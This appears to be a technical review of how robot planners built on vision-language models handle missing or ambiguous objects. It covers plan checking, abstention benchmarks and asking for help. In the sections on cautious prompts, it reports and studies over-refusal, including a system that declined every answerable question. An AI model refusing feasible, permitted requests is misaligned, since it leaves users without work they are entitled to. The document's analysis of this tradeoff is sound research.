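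In the first stage, a fast search picks five images, either by comparing the query with CLIP's image vectors or by comparing it with captions written by Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter VLM. In the second stage, the system chooses one of the five or rejects them all. The researchers compared four ways of doing this:

- The system returns the top match, so it never rejects anything.
- A language model reads the captions and decides.
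- SAM 3, the detector that Feng and colleagues tried during navigation, examines the five images. If it finds the object in none of them, the system reports that the object is absent.
- The language model reads the captions together with SAM 3's results and makes the final decision.

SAM 3 suits this job because, unlike a similarity search, it estimates whether the named object is anywhere in the image before trying to locate it.

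The table shows the caption search results converted to counts for 100 queries, 70 for objects that are present and 30 for objects that are absent. The last row is for a system that skips the search and runs SAM 3 on every stored image.

| How the system decides | Recall (%) | Specificity (%) | Present objects found | Absent objects rejected | Absent objects "found" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top match | 66.7 | 0.0 | 47 | 0 | 30 |
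| Language model | 76.8 | 8.5 | 54 | 3 | 27 |
| SAM 3 | 63.8 | 92.5 | 45 | 28 | 2 |
| Language model and SAM 3 | 78.3 | 77.5 | 55 | 23 | 7 |
| SAM 3 on every image | 72.5 | 67.6 | 51 | 20 | 10 |

With the language model alone, the robot would go looking for 27 of the 30 objects that were not there. With SAM 3 alone, it would go looking for only two of them, but it would also fail to find 25 of the 70 objects that were there. Using both finds ten of those 25 but produces five more false matches than SAM 3 alone.

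Paul and colleagues rank the methods by the harmonic mean of recall and specificity, which is zero for a system that never rejects anything. SAM 3 alone scores 75.5% and the combination 77.9%. The better choice for a household depends on how often people ask for things that aren't there. The combination gives more correct answers overall unless about half of all requests are for absent objects. But a false match may do more harm than a missed object, because the robot acts on it.

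SAM 3 missed some objects that were present, partly because of how people described them. When run on every image, it found 92% of the objects in short queries such as "microwave", but it did much worse on longer descriptions such as "backpack by the couch". A language model can interpret the longer descriptions and correct the detector, but it can also overrule the detector when the detector is right, which would explain the extra false matches.

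Searching every image rejected absent objects less reliably than searching five, because false alarms add up over more images, as they do in live navigation. It was also slower, with SAM 3 taking about two seconds for five images and three minutes for all 450 on the researchers' robot.

The published percentages don't quite fit the test as described. Eight apartments should give 800 queries, but every recall figure corresponds to a whole number out of 69, as if the results came from one set of 100 queries with 69 objects present and 31 absent. For the methods that can reject a query, the specificity figures imply 37 to 47 absent cases rather than 31, possibly because the count included some mistakes about present objects. If this reconstruction is right, the language model rejected at most 4 of 31 absent objects, while SAM 3 rejected at least 28. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but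 the discrepancy is too small to explain the gap between the methods.

A small trial with a physical robot gave similar results. The robot recorded about 450 images of a university corridor and four rooms, and the researchers tried 36 queries, 21 for present objects and 15 for absent ones. The caption search with SAM 3 found 18 of the 21 present objects and returned a match for one of the 15 absent ones. With so few absent objects, the 95% confidence interval for the rejection rate runs from about 70% to 99%. When the query was for a chair painted like an American flag, CLIP ranked two wrong images above the right one, and SAM 3 rejected both wrong images.

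### Why the language model finds dish soap

The language model is given only captions, not the pictures. In an example from Paul and colleagues, a search for dish soap returns captions that mention a kitchen sink and a bottle of cleaner, and the model may infer that dish soap is probably there too. The researchers encourage the model to use its language prior to infer objects that the captions don't mention, because no caption can list everything in a picture. This is a reasonable way to find real dish soap, and it probably explains part of the model's high recall.

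The search makes the model more likely to infer that the object is there. It selects the five captions most similar to "dish soap", so the model receives descriptions of sinks and cleaning products rather than beds and bookshelves. Captions also rarely list what is missing. If a caption doesn't mention dish soap, the text alone doesn't show whether the soap was absent or the VLM left it out.

The 8.5% therefore applies only to one model, Gemma 3, with a prompt that allowed guessing. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better. They didn't compare their prompt with a stricter one that accepts only objects named in a caption. Such a prompt would probably reject more absent objects, but it would also miss objects that are present but not named in the captions.

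### How much "not found" covers

The two-stage system reports that an object is absent when SAM 3 or the language model accepts none of the five stored images retrieved. The object could still be in a stored image that was not retrieved, or in a drawer that the robot never opened. Retrieving varied images helps. CLIP's top five were often consecutive frames of the same view, while the caption search returned images from more parts of the apartment.

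Hao and colleagues' system checks the map, then its labels for earlier images, then the images themselves. If all three fail, the robot tours the rooms to look for the object and reports it absent only after visiting every planned viewpoint. A detection counts only if it recurs at the same spot in several frames and a VLM then confirms it.

To test this final stage, the researchers sent it 44 queries directly, using two scanned homes. The system reported 20 of 22 present objects as present, but only 14 of 22 absent objects as absent. It placed only 10 of the 22 present objects within a metre of their true position, so some of its correct "present" answers may have been based on the wrong match.

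In all eight false matches, the image contained something that looked like the target. Some of these may have been real examples of the target that nobody had labelled, but Hao and colleagues counted all eight as errors. Stopping the tour halfway produced the same 14 correct rejections and eight false matches, so the second half corrected none of these errors.

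## How can a plan be checked against perception before the robot moves?

A planner that writes out its steps gives other software something to check. Suppose the plan is to open the dishwasher, pick up the knives, put them inside, close the door and switch the machine on. A check could work like this:

1. The software lists every object in the plan (the dishwasher and the knives) and every state that a step requires. Oloo and colleagues specify such conditions for each action. To put something into a container, for example, the robot must be holding it, and the container must be in view and open.
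2. It matches each name to an object that the robot has perceived. The knives match something on the table, but the dishwasher matches nothing.
3. It tests the conditions in order, assuming that the earlier steps worked. A closed dishwasher is acceptable at the start, because the plan opens it before the knives go in.
4. If everything passes, the robot carries out one step.
5. The robot looks again and compares the result with what the step should have achieved.
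6. If they differ, the planner writes a new plan from the corrected record of the scene, or the robot stops.

In a kitchen without a dishwasher, the check fails at step 2, while the knives are still on the table. If half the kitchen is out of sight, the robot should look there next. If it has seen the whole room, it should stop and report that it found no dishwasher.

Oloo and colleagues measured how much the checks before and after each action contribute. In simulated household tasks, they made actions fail at set rates, including half of all grasps. The robot completed 66.5% of tasks on average with both checks, 53.0% with only the check after each action, and 41.5% with only the check before. The later check mattered more, partly because many failures happened during the action. If a dishwasher is missing, the earlier check matters more because it can stop the robot before it picks up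 a knife.

The later check can also do harm. *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026) points out that if a VLM wrongly reports a step as complete, the robot moves on too early and later steps may fail as well. Its system therefore waits until signals from the arm and gripper suggest that the robot has finished, then asks the VLM about a visible result, such as whether there is a soda can in the trash can.

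### Giving the planner a list of objects

Some systems try to prevent the error by giving the planner a description of the room's contents before it writes a plan. *Embodied Task Planning with Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes one such planner, called TaPA. The robot photographs a room from several positions, an open-vocabulary detector names the objects, and the software merges the names into one list. A 7-billion-parameter language model, trained on 15,000 examples generated with GPT-3.5, then writes a plan from the list.

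TaPA's evaluation covered 60 tasks in AI2-THOR rooms. Three volunteers judged each plan against the true list of objects, and a plan counted as a success if at least two of them thought it would work. TaPA succeeded 61.1% of the time and GPT-3.5 54.7%. Both planners received the detected list, so this gap doesn't measure the benefit of having one. LLaVA, a VLM that received a single picture and no list, succeeded 22.4% of the time.

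TaPA's plans still failed because of nonexistent objects in 13.3% of cases, compared with 18.3% for GPT-3.5 and 40.0% for LLaVA. Putting an object list in the prompt does not prevent the planner from naming other objects. Ordinary code could reject any plan that names an object not on the list, but TaPA has no such step.

The choice of pictures made more difference than the choice between TaPA and GPT-3.5. TaPA succeeded 61.1% of the time with about 23 pictures per room, taken from the centres of different areas, and 42.0% of the time with about 782 pictures from a fine grid. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to false detections in the extra pictures, which added objects that weren't there to the list. They appear to have compared these arrangements on the same 60 tasks as the main result, so the 61.1% may be slightly too high.

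*TrySee* (Hofele, Trapp and colleagues, 2026) links the list more closely to the robot's movements. A separate vision module labels the objects, marks them on the image and supplies a position for each label. The planner has to use these labels, which the software converts into positions for the arm, so an invented label should give the arm nowhere to go. The VLM plans one short step at a time, then compares images from before and after to judge whether the step worked.

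The tests covered 11 sequences in each of five specialised tasks, including assembling a computer, operating an aircraft cockpit and dismantling heat meters. The VLM alone planned 3.6% of the sequences correctly, while the full system planned 81.8% correctly. Accuracy in judging results rose from 50.2%, about what guessing would give, to 91.2% with the full system. The share of sequences with no errors in planning or judging rose from zero to 67.3%.

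These gains would probably be smaller on a household robot, because the researchers chose objects that general-purpose VLMs recognise poorly. Four of the tasks also used hand-annotated images, so there were no detection errors. In the heat-meter task, which used a real robot arm and a detector trained on 181 labelled examples, the full system got 10 of the 11 sequences entirely right.

### Simulating the whole plan

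A list of object names can't show that a plan's steps are in the wrong order. *SayPlan* (Rana, Haviland and colleagues, 2023) runs the whole plan on a scene graph before the robot moves. The graph records each object's location, state and permitted actions. For example, it might record that a coffee machine is in the kitchen, is switched off and can be turned on.

GPT-4 first explores the graph room by room to find the parts relevant to the task, then writes a plan. A simulator goes through the plan step by step. If a step is to take a banana from a closed fridge, the simulator returns a message such as "cannot pick up banana", and GPT-4 revises the plan, up to a limit of five revisions.

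SayPlan was tested on graphs of an office floor with 37 rooms and a three-storey house with 28. Two baselines used the same kind of graph without the simulator's feedback. The better baseline produced executable plans for 80% of simple tasks and 13.3% of long ones, while SayPlan did so for 100% and 86.6%.

Correctness improved much less. SayPlan and both baselines each produced correct plans for 93.3% of simple tasks. On long tasks, SayPlan scored 73.3% and the better baseline scored 66.7%. At least 13% of SayPlan's long plans could therefore run but would not do what the person wanted. The plan described earlier, which turned on a shower instead of a washing machine, would pass such a simulation.

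The feedback also removed few invented objects. It eliminated missing actions, which had affected at least 20% of each baseline's plans, but errors involving things not on the graph fell only from 10% to 6.67%. This was probably a drop from three plans to two, since the percentages fit a set of 30 planning tasks. Rana and colleagues believe more revisions would fix the rest. But in Chakraborty and colleagues' tests, models often kept using objects the task needed even after being told those objects were absent.

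The simulator also depends on a graph that somebody built in advance, and it assumes that objects stay where they were. If the owner has since replaced the dishwasher with a cupboard, the plan will still pass, so the robot also needs to check the kitchen with its camera.

### Watching while the robot works

A scene can change in the middle of a step, so *ProAct-VLM* (Ahmed, Moured and colleagues, 2026) monitors it continuously. A detector and tracking software update a numbered list of objects and their positions more than 20 times a second. If an object appears or disappears, or the person changes the goal, the robot stops. The VLM then receives the new list and a numbered picture, and writes a new plan.

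The researchers tested the system with a robot arm that sorted items, such as a cube and a banana, into two baskets. Six of the seven scenarios involved a change partway through. With GPT-4o, 89% of the plans achieved the goal. A prompt modelled on two earlier systems gave GPT-4o a picture and object names but no numbers, and it succeeded 50% of the time.

That gain came from identifying objects by number, not from watching continuously. The unnumbered prompt failed every time in the two scenarios with identical cubes, because "blue cube" could mean either one. Ahmed and colleagues argue that a robot that watches continuously would avoid reaching for something that has just been removed. This is plausible, but they support it by reasoning through examples and report no success rates for the comparison.

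Continuous monitoring would not catch a dishwasher that was never there, because its absence is not a change. Only the initial list could reveal the problem. ProAct-VLM also needs the names and 3D models of the objects in advance and a camera that can see the whole workspace. These conditions are much easier to meet at a sorting table than in a home.

### What an imperfect check costs

Even an accurate check will reject many good plans if it has to examine many objects. Suppose a plan refers to eight objects, all of them present, and the check correctly accepts each one 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole plan passes is

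0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

About a third of valid plans would fail. For 95% of valid plans to pass, the check would have to accept each real object about 99.4% of the time.

Most rejections could then be mistakes. Suppose that out of 100 plans, 90 are valid and ten include one absent object, which the check detects 90% of the time. It would reject about 30 of the valid plans and nine of the faulty ones, so about three in four rejected plans would be valid. A robot that gave up after every rejection would frustrate its owner by abandoning about a third of its valid plans.

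Checking a doubtful object again helps if the second result is independent of the first. Accepting an object that passes either check would raise the pass rate to 99.75% for each real object and to about 98% for the whole plan. But an absent object would also get two chances to pass, so the chance of accepting a missing dishwasher would rise from 10% to 19%. As with successive camera frames, the benefit is smaller if both checks use nearly the same view.

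Counting references also overstates the problem when a plan mentions the same object repeatedly. The dishwasher plan refers to the dishwasher four times, but the software has to identify it only once. The software still has to recheck the door, since opening the door changes its state.

Rejecting a plan is useful only if the rejection can stop the robot. *Verify2Act* (2026) describes an arm that arranges coloured blocks. The system considers three candidate plans at a time, and a critic accepts or rejects them using a model's predictions of what would happen. It allows at most two rounds of replanning. In one version, the critic had accepted only 61.8% of the plans the robot carried out, so the robot often acted without approval. This may be reasonable when the robot is moving blocks, but it would be a bad rule for a robot handling knives.

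### Missed objects and different names

A robot can easily miss a dishwasher whose door matches the cupboards. TaPA's results show that taking more pictures can make the list of detected objects worse. Oloo and colleagues' system instead takes extra pictures mainly of the object in doubt, so it won't help if the VLM is confident that the dishwasher is a cupboard.

Different names for the same object, such as "pail" and "bucket", can also cause false rejections. Wu and colleagues' volunteers accepted synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup", and parts of listed objects, such as the lid of a trash can. Software could match names by meaning, but it would have to accept "cup" for "mug" without accepting "oven" for "dishwasher".

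TrySee and ProAct-VLM avoid much of this problem by requiring the planner to refer to objects by the vision system's labels or numbers. If the list of detected objects ends at 5, a plan to pick up object 7 is invalid. But the planner could choose the oven's number when it needs a dishwasher, so the software should also compare the chosen object's type with the person's request.

### Objects the robot hasn't seen yet

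If the knives are in a closed drawer, the check won't find them. It should mark them as "not seen yet" and let the planner add a search. A yes-or-no check would reject the plan, even though the robot only has to open the drawer.

*ExploreVLM* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds this check into the plan. If something is missing or uncertain, the planner adds an exploration stage before the stage that completes the task. In one example, the robot has to put fruit into whichever of two drawers contains only fruit, so the planner leaves the destination open until the robot has looked inside both. In another, the requested Pepsi could be in a cabinet or a fridge.

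Once the robot has opened every drawer without finding the knives, their status should change from "not seen yet" to "not found". Removing the knives from the plan would make it pass the check, but the robot would then run an empty dishwasher.

### When the planner checks its own work

Using the same VLM to write and check a plan is convenient, but the VLM may make the same mistake twice. Suppose it mistakes a steel oven for a dishwasher in 10% of kitchens. If a second model makes this error equally often but independently, both will be wrong in only 1% of kitchens, whereas the original VLM could repeat its error in nearly 10% if it checks the plan against the same picture.

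Some systems use instructions to try to make the checker more sceptical. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) gives a VLM the picture that the planner used and a checklist of faults, such as claims that conflict with the picture or objects outside the permitted list. *MotorMind* (2026) tells its checker that it is not the robot that acted and need not agree with the robot's claims. Such instructions may discourage automatic agreement, but they don't give the checker any new evidence about the scene.

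Self-checking is better suited to logical errors. In the fruit example, Lou and colleagues had the model review its own plan. It added a missing instruction to pick up the banana and revised the plan to move a cup that was blocking a drawer. The model could find both errors by comparing the plan with its description of the scene.

In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) tested different pairings of checker and planner. The checker, a language model, looked for unnecessary, contradictory or missing steps in household tasks, and the planner, which could be the same model, revised them. Three of the four models had their best balance of precision and recall as checkers when the same model did the revising. This is only weak evidence that sharing a model is safe, because people had carried out the original steps, so the checker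 wasn't reviewing steps it had generated, and neither model used images.

A separate detector gives the planner evidence from outside the VLM. Ahmed and colleagues compared two prompts that both included a picture with numbered objects. The VLM had to identify each object itself in one prompt, while the detector supplied the names in the other. The table shows the percentage of plans that achieved the goal.

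| Planner | VLM identifies the objects | Detector supplies the names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 100 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47.1 | 70 |

The detector helped the weakest planner most and made almost no difference to Gemini. Without the detector, about 30% of failures came from misidentified objects, such as a cube mistaken for a box of sugar. This suggests that a detector can correct some of a VLM's visual errors, although the experiment tested the information given to the planner, not a separate check of the finished plan.

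For *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a separate vision-language model to find faults in plans. They made many of its training examples by taking correct plans and changing an object, deleting a step or altering the order. On 140 plans for a real robot arm, Guardian judged 89% correctly and GPT-4o judged 85%, a difference of about six plans. To make the wrong-object examples, the researchers gave a language model the visible objects and asked it to change an object in the plan, so the test probably included few objects that were missing from the scene. GPT-4o also hadn't written the plans it judged, so the comparison doesn't measure how often a model overlooks its own mistakes.

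Adding a detector can also create a new shared error. In TrySee, the same vision module informs both planning and checking, so if it labels an oven as a dishwasher, both stages receive the wrong label. A second detector with different training might catch the error, and so might a different kind of evidence. For example, the robot could open the door and look for dish racks before it picks up the knives.

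## Will a planner decline when the object is missing?

If a robot has searched the kitchen and found no dishwasher, its planner shouldn't tell it to put the knives in one. The planner could decline the task, report that there is no dishwasher, or ask where else the knives should go. Researchers call these responses abstention. Planners seldom abstain by default. Adding a few sentences to the prompt can make them abstain much more often, but it can also make them refuse requests they could have handled.

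### Instructions that a robot should not follow

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* presents RoboAbstention, a benchmark of 6,069 instructions for 1,250 still images from five robotics datasets. The robot should decline every instruction. The researchers created them in three stages:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the objects in each image, with their colour, size, state and location, and proposed some objects that were not there.
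2. Fixed rules searched the list for reasons to decline. For example, if a monitor is already off, "turn off the monitor" has a false premise.
3. Software used the results to fill in 171 templates, and the researchers kept at most one instruction per category for each image.

The table shows the eight categories and how often six VLMs abstained, on average.

| Category | Example | Instructions | Abstention (%) |
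|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | Fetch a rubber duck when there isn't one | 1,250 | 41.3 |
| Subjective request | Hand over the user's favourite drink | 242 | 25.0 |
| Contradiction | Hand over a block without touching it | 837 | 23.7 |
| Missing capability | Report whether an orange smells bad | 1,067 | 17.9 |
| Underspecified request | Move "that" over "there" | 1,246 | 12.0 |
| False premise | Turn off a monitor that is already off | 957 | 11.6 |
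| Physically impossible | Put a keyboard inside a cup | 50 | 9.3 |
| Ambiguous object | Move the wooden block when there are several | 420 | 2.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, abstaining on 39.0% of all instructions and 75.2% of those about missing objects. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model designed for robots, abstained on 16.5% overall and 31.7% when the object was missing. GPT-5.4 abstained on 12.9% overall and acted on about nine in ten requests for missing objects. Its two smaller versions had similar overall rates, so size made little difference.

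The very low rate for ambiguous objects is less worrying than it looks, because one template can produce "pick up the red bowl" for a scene with two red bowls, and many people would be happy with either bowl.

### How far to trust the labels

The researchers don't report having people check the finished instructions. If Claude overlooked a mug in the first stage, the benchmark could treat an order to fetch the mug as impossible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the six planners. It may have overlooked the same objects both times, which would raise its score.

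GPT-5.4 Mini classified each reply as abstaining or acting. To check its accuracy, four people labelled 200 replies, agreeing unanimously on 180 and settling the rest by discussion. The model's labels matched their final labels on 195 replies. It missed two of the 53 abstentions and wrongly counted three of the 147 other replies as abstentions.

A bigger limitation is the choice of missing objects. Claude was instructed to propose objects that would be "surprising or implausible" in the scene, preferably small enough for a robot to carry. A missing dishwasher in a kitchen fits neither description. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence on objects that are typical of a room, which models are most likely to assume are present because of language priors. Khayatan and colleagues found that VLMs were worse at denying that plausible objects were present than unrelated ones, so abstention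 rates for a missing dishwasher would probably be below 41.3%.

### What the planner did instead

GPT-5.4 acted on 5,289 of the 6,069 instructions. GPT-5.4 Mini described what went wrong in each case and sorted the descriptions into groups. In the largest group (964 cases), the planner picked one of several possible targets without asking. Three other large groups are more relevant to missing objects:

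- **Overconfident grounding (702 cases):** The planner treats an uncertain match as if the image had confirmed it, then plans around that object.
- **Invented target (430 cases):** The planner names an object that the image doesn't support. In one example, it describes picking up a red card beside a box, but there is no card.
- **Search and act (287 cases):** The planner adds a search and then continues as if the robot will find the object. In one example, the robot will scan a desk for a missing note and then pick it up.

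These groups span the eight categories, so the counts don't show how many cases involved a missing object. Some groups overlap. In a smaller group, the planner gave real objects new roles, such as treating a bowl as a candle and a nearby can as a source of matches.

Whether searching should count as a failure is debatable, since the prompt described the robot as able to move around. Under the judge's instructions, "I would first scan the area to locate it" counts as abstention, so two very similar plans could receive opposite labels.

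### More reasoning, less abstention

The researchers ran GPT-5.4 Mini at four levels of reasoning effort. Its overall abstention rate was 14.2% with no reasoning, 14.8% at the low setting, 11.6% at medium and 9.8% at high. For missing objects, the rate fell with each increase in effort, from 12.7% to 9.4%, 7.0% and 4.6%. The researchers suggest that extra reasoning helps the model find a workaround instead of recognising that the task is impossible.

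Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, found a similar but less consistent effect in questions about homes. The "thinking" version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model declined 21.7% of unanswerable questions, while the ordinary version declined 31.3%. The 8-billion-parameter model also declined fewer with thinking than without, but the smallest model declined slightly more. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate barely changed. These results, along with the higher hallucination rate that Chakraborty and colleagues measured for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on, are good evidence that more reasoning doesn't reliably make a planner more cautious.

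### Permission to decline

RoboAbstention's default prompt tells the planner to say what it would do "to complete the task" and never mentions declining. RoboAbstention also tests three alternative prompts on a subset of 1,000 instructions. One gives the planner permission to abstain and lists reasons for doing so. Another gives permission and nine examples, eight of which show a robot abstaining. The third combines the list with the examples.

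| Prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (%) | GPT-5.4 Mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 18.2 | 15.4 |
| Permission and reasons | 90.8 | 88.3 |
| Permission and examples | 90.5 | 76.0 |
| All three | 93.6 | 88.6 |

Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments did not establish whether planners invent objects because the prompt pushes them to complete the task. The jump from 18.2% to 90.8% supports that explanation, because the images and the model stayed the same. It suggests that the planner could often recognise the problem but responded as if it had to act. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the prompt not only allows the planner to decline but also lists reasons that closely follow the benchmark's own categories, which tells the planner what kinds of problem to expect.

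RoboAbstention contains no feasible instructions, so its scores also don't measure how often a planner wrongly refuses them. A planner that refused everything would score 100%. One that abstains on 93.6% of the benchmark's instructions might carry out nearly every feasible instruction, or it might refuse most of them.

### What a cautious prompt can cost

Wu and colleagues measured both kinds of error. They first had 50 people watch video tours of homes and other indoor spaces and write questions for a robot. Of the 500 questions, 32.4% could not be answered from the video. They then built AbstainEQA, which pairs 1,636 questions from OpenEQA with 1,636 that a robot should decline. Human annotators wrote the new questions, and two others reviewed them. Some require a personal opinion or information that the video doesn't show, while others are about something that isn't there, such as what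 the teddy bear on the bed is made of when the bed is empty.

People correctly declined 91.2% of the unanswerable questions, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined 42.8%. People declined 94.2% of questions with a false premise, Gemini 39.7% and GPT-5 13.2%. GPT-4o judged the replies and missed about 15% of abstentions in a comparison with human labels, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. These models are now a year or more old.

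The researchers then tried two prompts that allow the model to abstain. The short one mentions that the question may require abstention. The detailed one lists five reasons to abstain and instructs the model not to guess. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answers from recorded images, and HM-EQA, an agent that explores a simulated home. The paper doesn't give the rate of wrongly declined questions, but readers can calculate it from the published precision because each test has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

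| System and prompt | Unanswerable questions declined (%) | Answerable questions declined (%) | Correct decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, default | 28.6 | 8.6 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, short | 75.9 | 57.6 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, detailed | 61.9 | 41.2 | 60.4 |
| HM-EQA, default | 27.2 | 20.7 | 53.3 |
| HM-EQA, short | 81.5 | 64.7 | 58.4 |
| HM-EQA, detailed | 99.5 | 100.0 | 49.7 |

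With the detailed prompt, HM-EQA declined nearly every unanswerable question, but it also declined every answerable one. It would score almost perfectly on a benchmark like RoboAbstention, which counts only the unanswerable questions. The prompts made Qwen decline more often but left its overall accuracy almost unchanged, so it got no better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

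Overall accuracy also depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. If that share were 32.4% in a household, as in the survey, Qwen would make the right decision about whether to answer in about 71 of 100 cases with the default prompt and 53 with the short one. With the short prompt, it would correctly decline about 15 more unanswerable questions but wrongly decline about 33 more answerable ones.

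A stronger model might handle the same prompts better. With its default prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined only about 4% of answerable questions, so it has more room to become cautious. But the researchers tried the prompts only on the two systems in the table, so their results can't be used to infer how often Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 or GPT-5.4 Mini would over-refuse.

### Correcting the request

Correcting a mistaken question is sometimes more useful than refusing to answer it. If somebody asks about the stove in a living room that has only a fireplace, the robot can point out the mistake and answer about the fireplace. In *NoisyEQA*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) scored this ability with 500 questions, each containing a wrong premise. Some questions name an object that isn't in the scene, and others get a real object's colour, location or identity wrong.

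For one group of questions, the researchers found the ten objects most similar to the real one, and people chose a replacement that belonged to the same category or had a similar use, such as "stove" for "fireplace". These questions resemble the missing-dishwasher problem more than RoboAbstention's surprising objects do, because the false object makes sense in the room.

The benchmark scores agents separately on detecting the mistake and on correcting it. The researchers also propose a prompt that asks the agent to compare the question with what it sees before answering. They report that existing agents often missed the mistake and that the prompt improved their answers. All 500 questions contain a mistake, so the benchmark can't measure how often the prompt makes an agent "correct" a question that was right.

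### Training a model to decline

Training seems to teach a model to decline unanswerable questions without making it decline many answerable ones. In the AbstainEQA study, Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 83.3% of unanswerable questions after training on examples of when to answer and when to abstain, up from 26.9% before. It wrongly declined only about 10% of answerable ones, and its overall accuracy rose from 59.6% to 86.5%.

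However, the model had learned to recognise the questions by their wording. Its accuracy was 85.9% when the researchers replaced the images with random ones, and 86.5% when they trained it on text alone. Even a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 85.9%. Words such as "who" were a strong clue, since a video often doesn't show who did something. That shortcut fails when the answer depends on the scene. The trained model responded the same way to the same question in different homes, even when it should have answered in one home and declined in another.

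In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model to reject impossible instructions before moving. Their method, Instruct-Verify-and-Act (IVA), builds on LLARVA, a model that predicts a robot arm's movements. The training data cover nine simulated tasks, with 800 episodes each. In about 65% of the episodes, the instructions for some steps name a plausible but absent object, such as a safe when the scene has only a jar. About 20% include an absurd object, such as an elephant. The model should reply that it can't see a safe and ask whether the person meant the jar, but if asked for an elephant, it should just stop.

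The tests paired ordinary and impossible instructions across 225 episodes. IVA detected every plausible absent object, while LLARVA detected none. Hsieh and colleagues give a detection rate of 97.8% for absurd objects, but their results for individual tasks average 95.6%, and 97.8% is the average for both kinds together. (The abstract in the publisher's record also gives much smaller improvements than the paper, but the task results support the paper's figures.)

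IVA completed 42.7% of the ordinary tasks and LLARVA 38.7%, a difference within the margin of error. This is encouraging, since widespread refusal of valid instructions should have lowered IVA's rate. But both models failed more than half of the ordinary tasks, and neither ever closed the jar. A wrongful refusal doesn't lower the success rate if the robot would have failed the task anyway. Reporting refusals of valid instructions separately would show how often they occur.

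IVA may also have learned to reject false instructions from their wording rather than from the images. One false instruction tells the robot to open a bottle, but none of the nine tasks involves opening bottles. A model could reject that phrase without checking the image for a bottle, and the researchers report no test without images. They also acknowledge that IVA can't handle a conversation with several turns, so it is unclear what the robot would do after asking about the jar.

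Another option is to leave the action model unchanged and add a gate before it that keeps the robot still if the instruction contains no task. Jang and colleagues found that a gate worked for five of six models when the instruction was empty or meaningless. With the sixth model, the gate let through 34.0% of episodes with the instruction "xxx", and the robot completed a task in most of those. But an instruction to load a dishwasher that isn't there does contain a task, so a gate for missing objects would also have to check the scene.

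Prompting is easier to try than training, and RoboAbstention shows that it can greatly change a planner's behaviour. Training could teach a model to make finer distinctions, but only if the training examples require it to use the images. The evidence so far doesn't show that either approach makes a planner reliably tell whether a dishwasher is there.

### Testing valid and impossible instructions together

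A fair test would use pairs of scenes, as Shelton and colleagues did for question answering. The planner would get credit for a pair only if it made a suitable plan in the kitchen with a dishwasher and declined in the one without, so a planner that always refused would score zero.

A test should use missing objects that are typical of the room, with some surprising ones for comparison. The robot should be able to complete most of the valid tasks, so that wrongful refusals show up in the results. Because one image can't prove that an object is absent from a whole room, the test should either show the entire room or accept a plan to search. Scorers should record searching, asking and declining separately instead of labeling every reply "act" or "abstain". Some robots can already report "not found" after exploring, and others ask for help when their confidence is low.

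RoboAbstention could provide part of this test with little extra work. Its first stage already lists the objects in each image, so software could fill many of the same templates with visible objects to produce valid instructions. Running Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 on those instructions, with the prompt that scored 93.6%, would show how many it refuses.

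## How does a robot decide when to ask a person for help?

The instruction "Put the bowl in the microwave" is ambiguous if there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. The robot can ask which bowl to use instead of refusing, because the person could answer in a word. It should ask when its planner is unsure, but the planner's stated confidence may be badly calibrated.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. The method checks how much confidence the model gave to the right step in several hundred labelled examples, then uses the results to set a cut-off for new requests.

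### From a request to a question

KnowNo works like this:

1. A language model receives a written list of the objects in view, the instruction and a few worked examples. It writes four different next steps.
2. The software adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order.
3. It asks the model which letter is correct and reads off the probability of each letter.
4. It keeps every option whose probability reaches the cut-off. These options form the prediction set.
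5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the person chooses from the set or stops the robot.

Scoring answer letters instead of whole sentences avoids a bias against long answers. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so a wordy step gets a low probability even when it is right. In simulated tasks with vague numbers, such as "a few blocks", switching from letters to whole sentences raised the average number of options kept from 2.17 to 4.06 and the share of tasks in which the robot asked for help from 79% to 100%.

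### Where the cut-off comes from

The designer collects N cases in which the right step is known and gives each a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in that step. A high score means that the model thought the right step unlikely. If ε is the share of errors the designer will accept, the software sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one in position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Call that score q. The robot keeps any option with a confidence of at least 1 − q.

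With 19 cases and a 10% error allowance, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.72, the cut-off is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. Suppose somebody tells the robot to put the knives away, and the model assigns a confidence of 0.55 to the drawer, 0.31 to the knife block and 0.14 to the other three options combined. The drawer and the block are both above the cut-off, so the robot asks which one the person meant. If their confidences had been 0.80 and 0.12, the robot would have used the drawer without asking.

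The 90% follows from ranking the new case's score together with the 19 old ones. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 positions (ignoring ties). If it lands in the lowest 18, it is no higher than q and the right step stays in the set, so the chance of keeping the right step is 18/20, or 90%.

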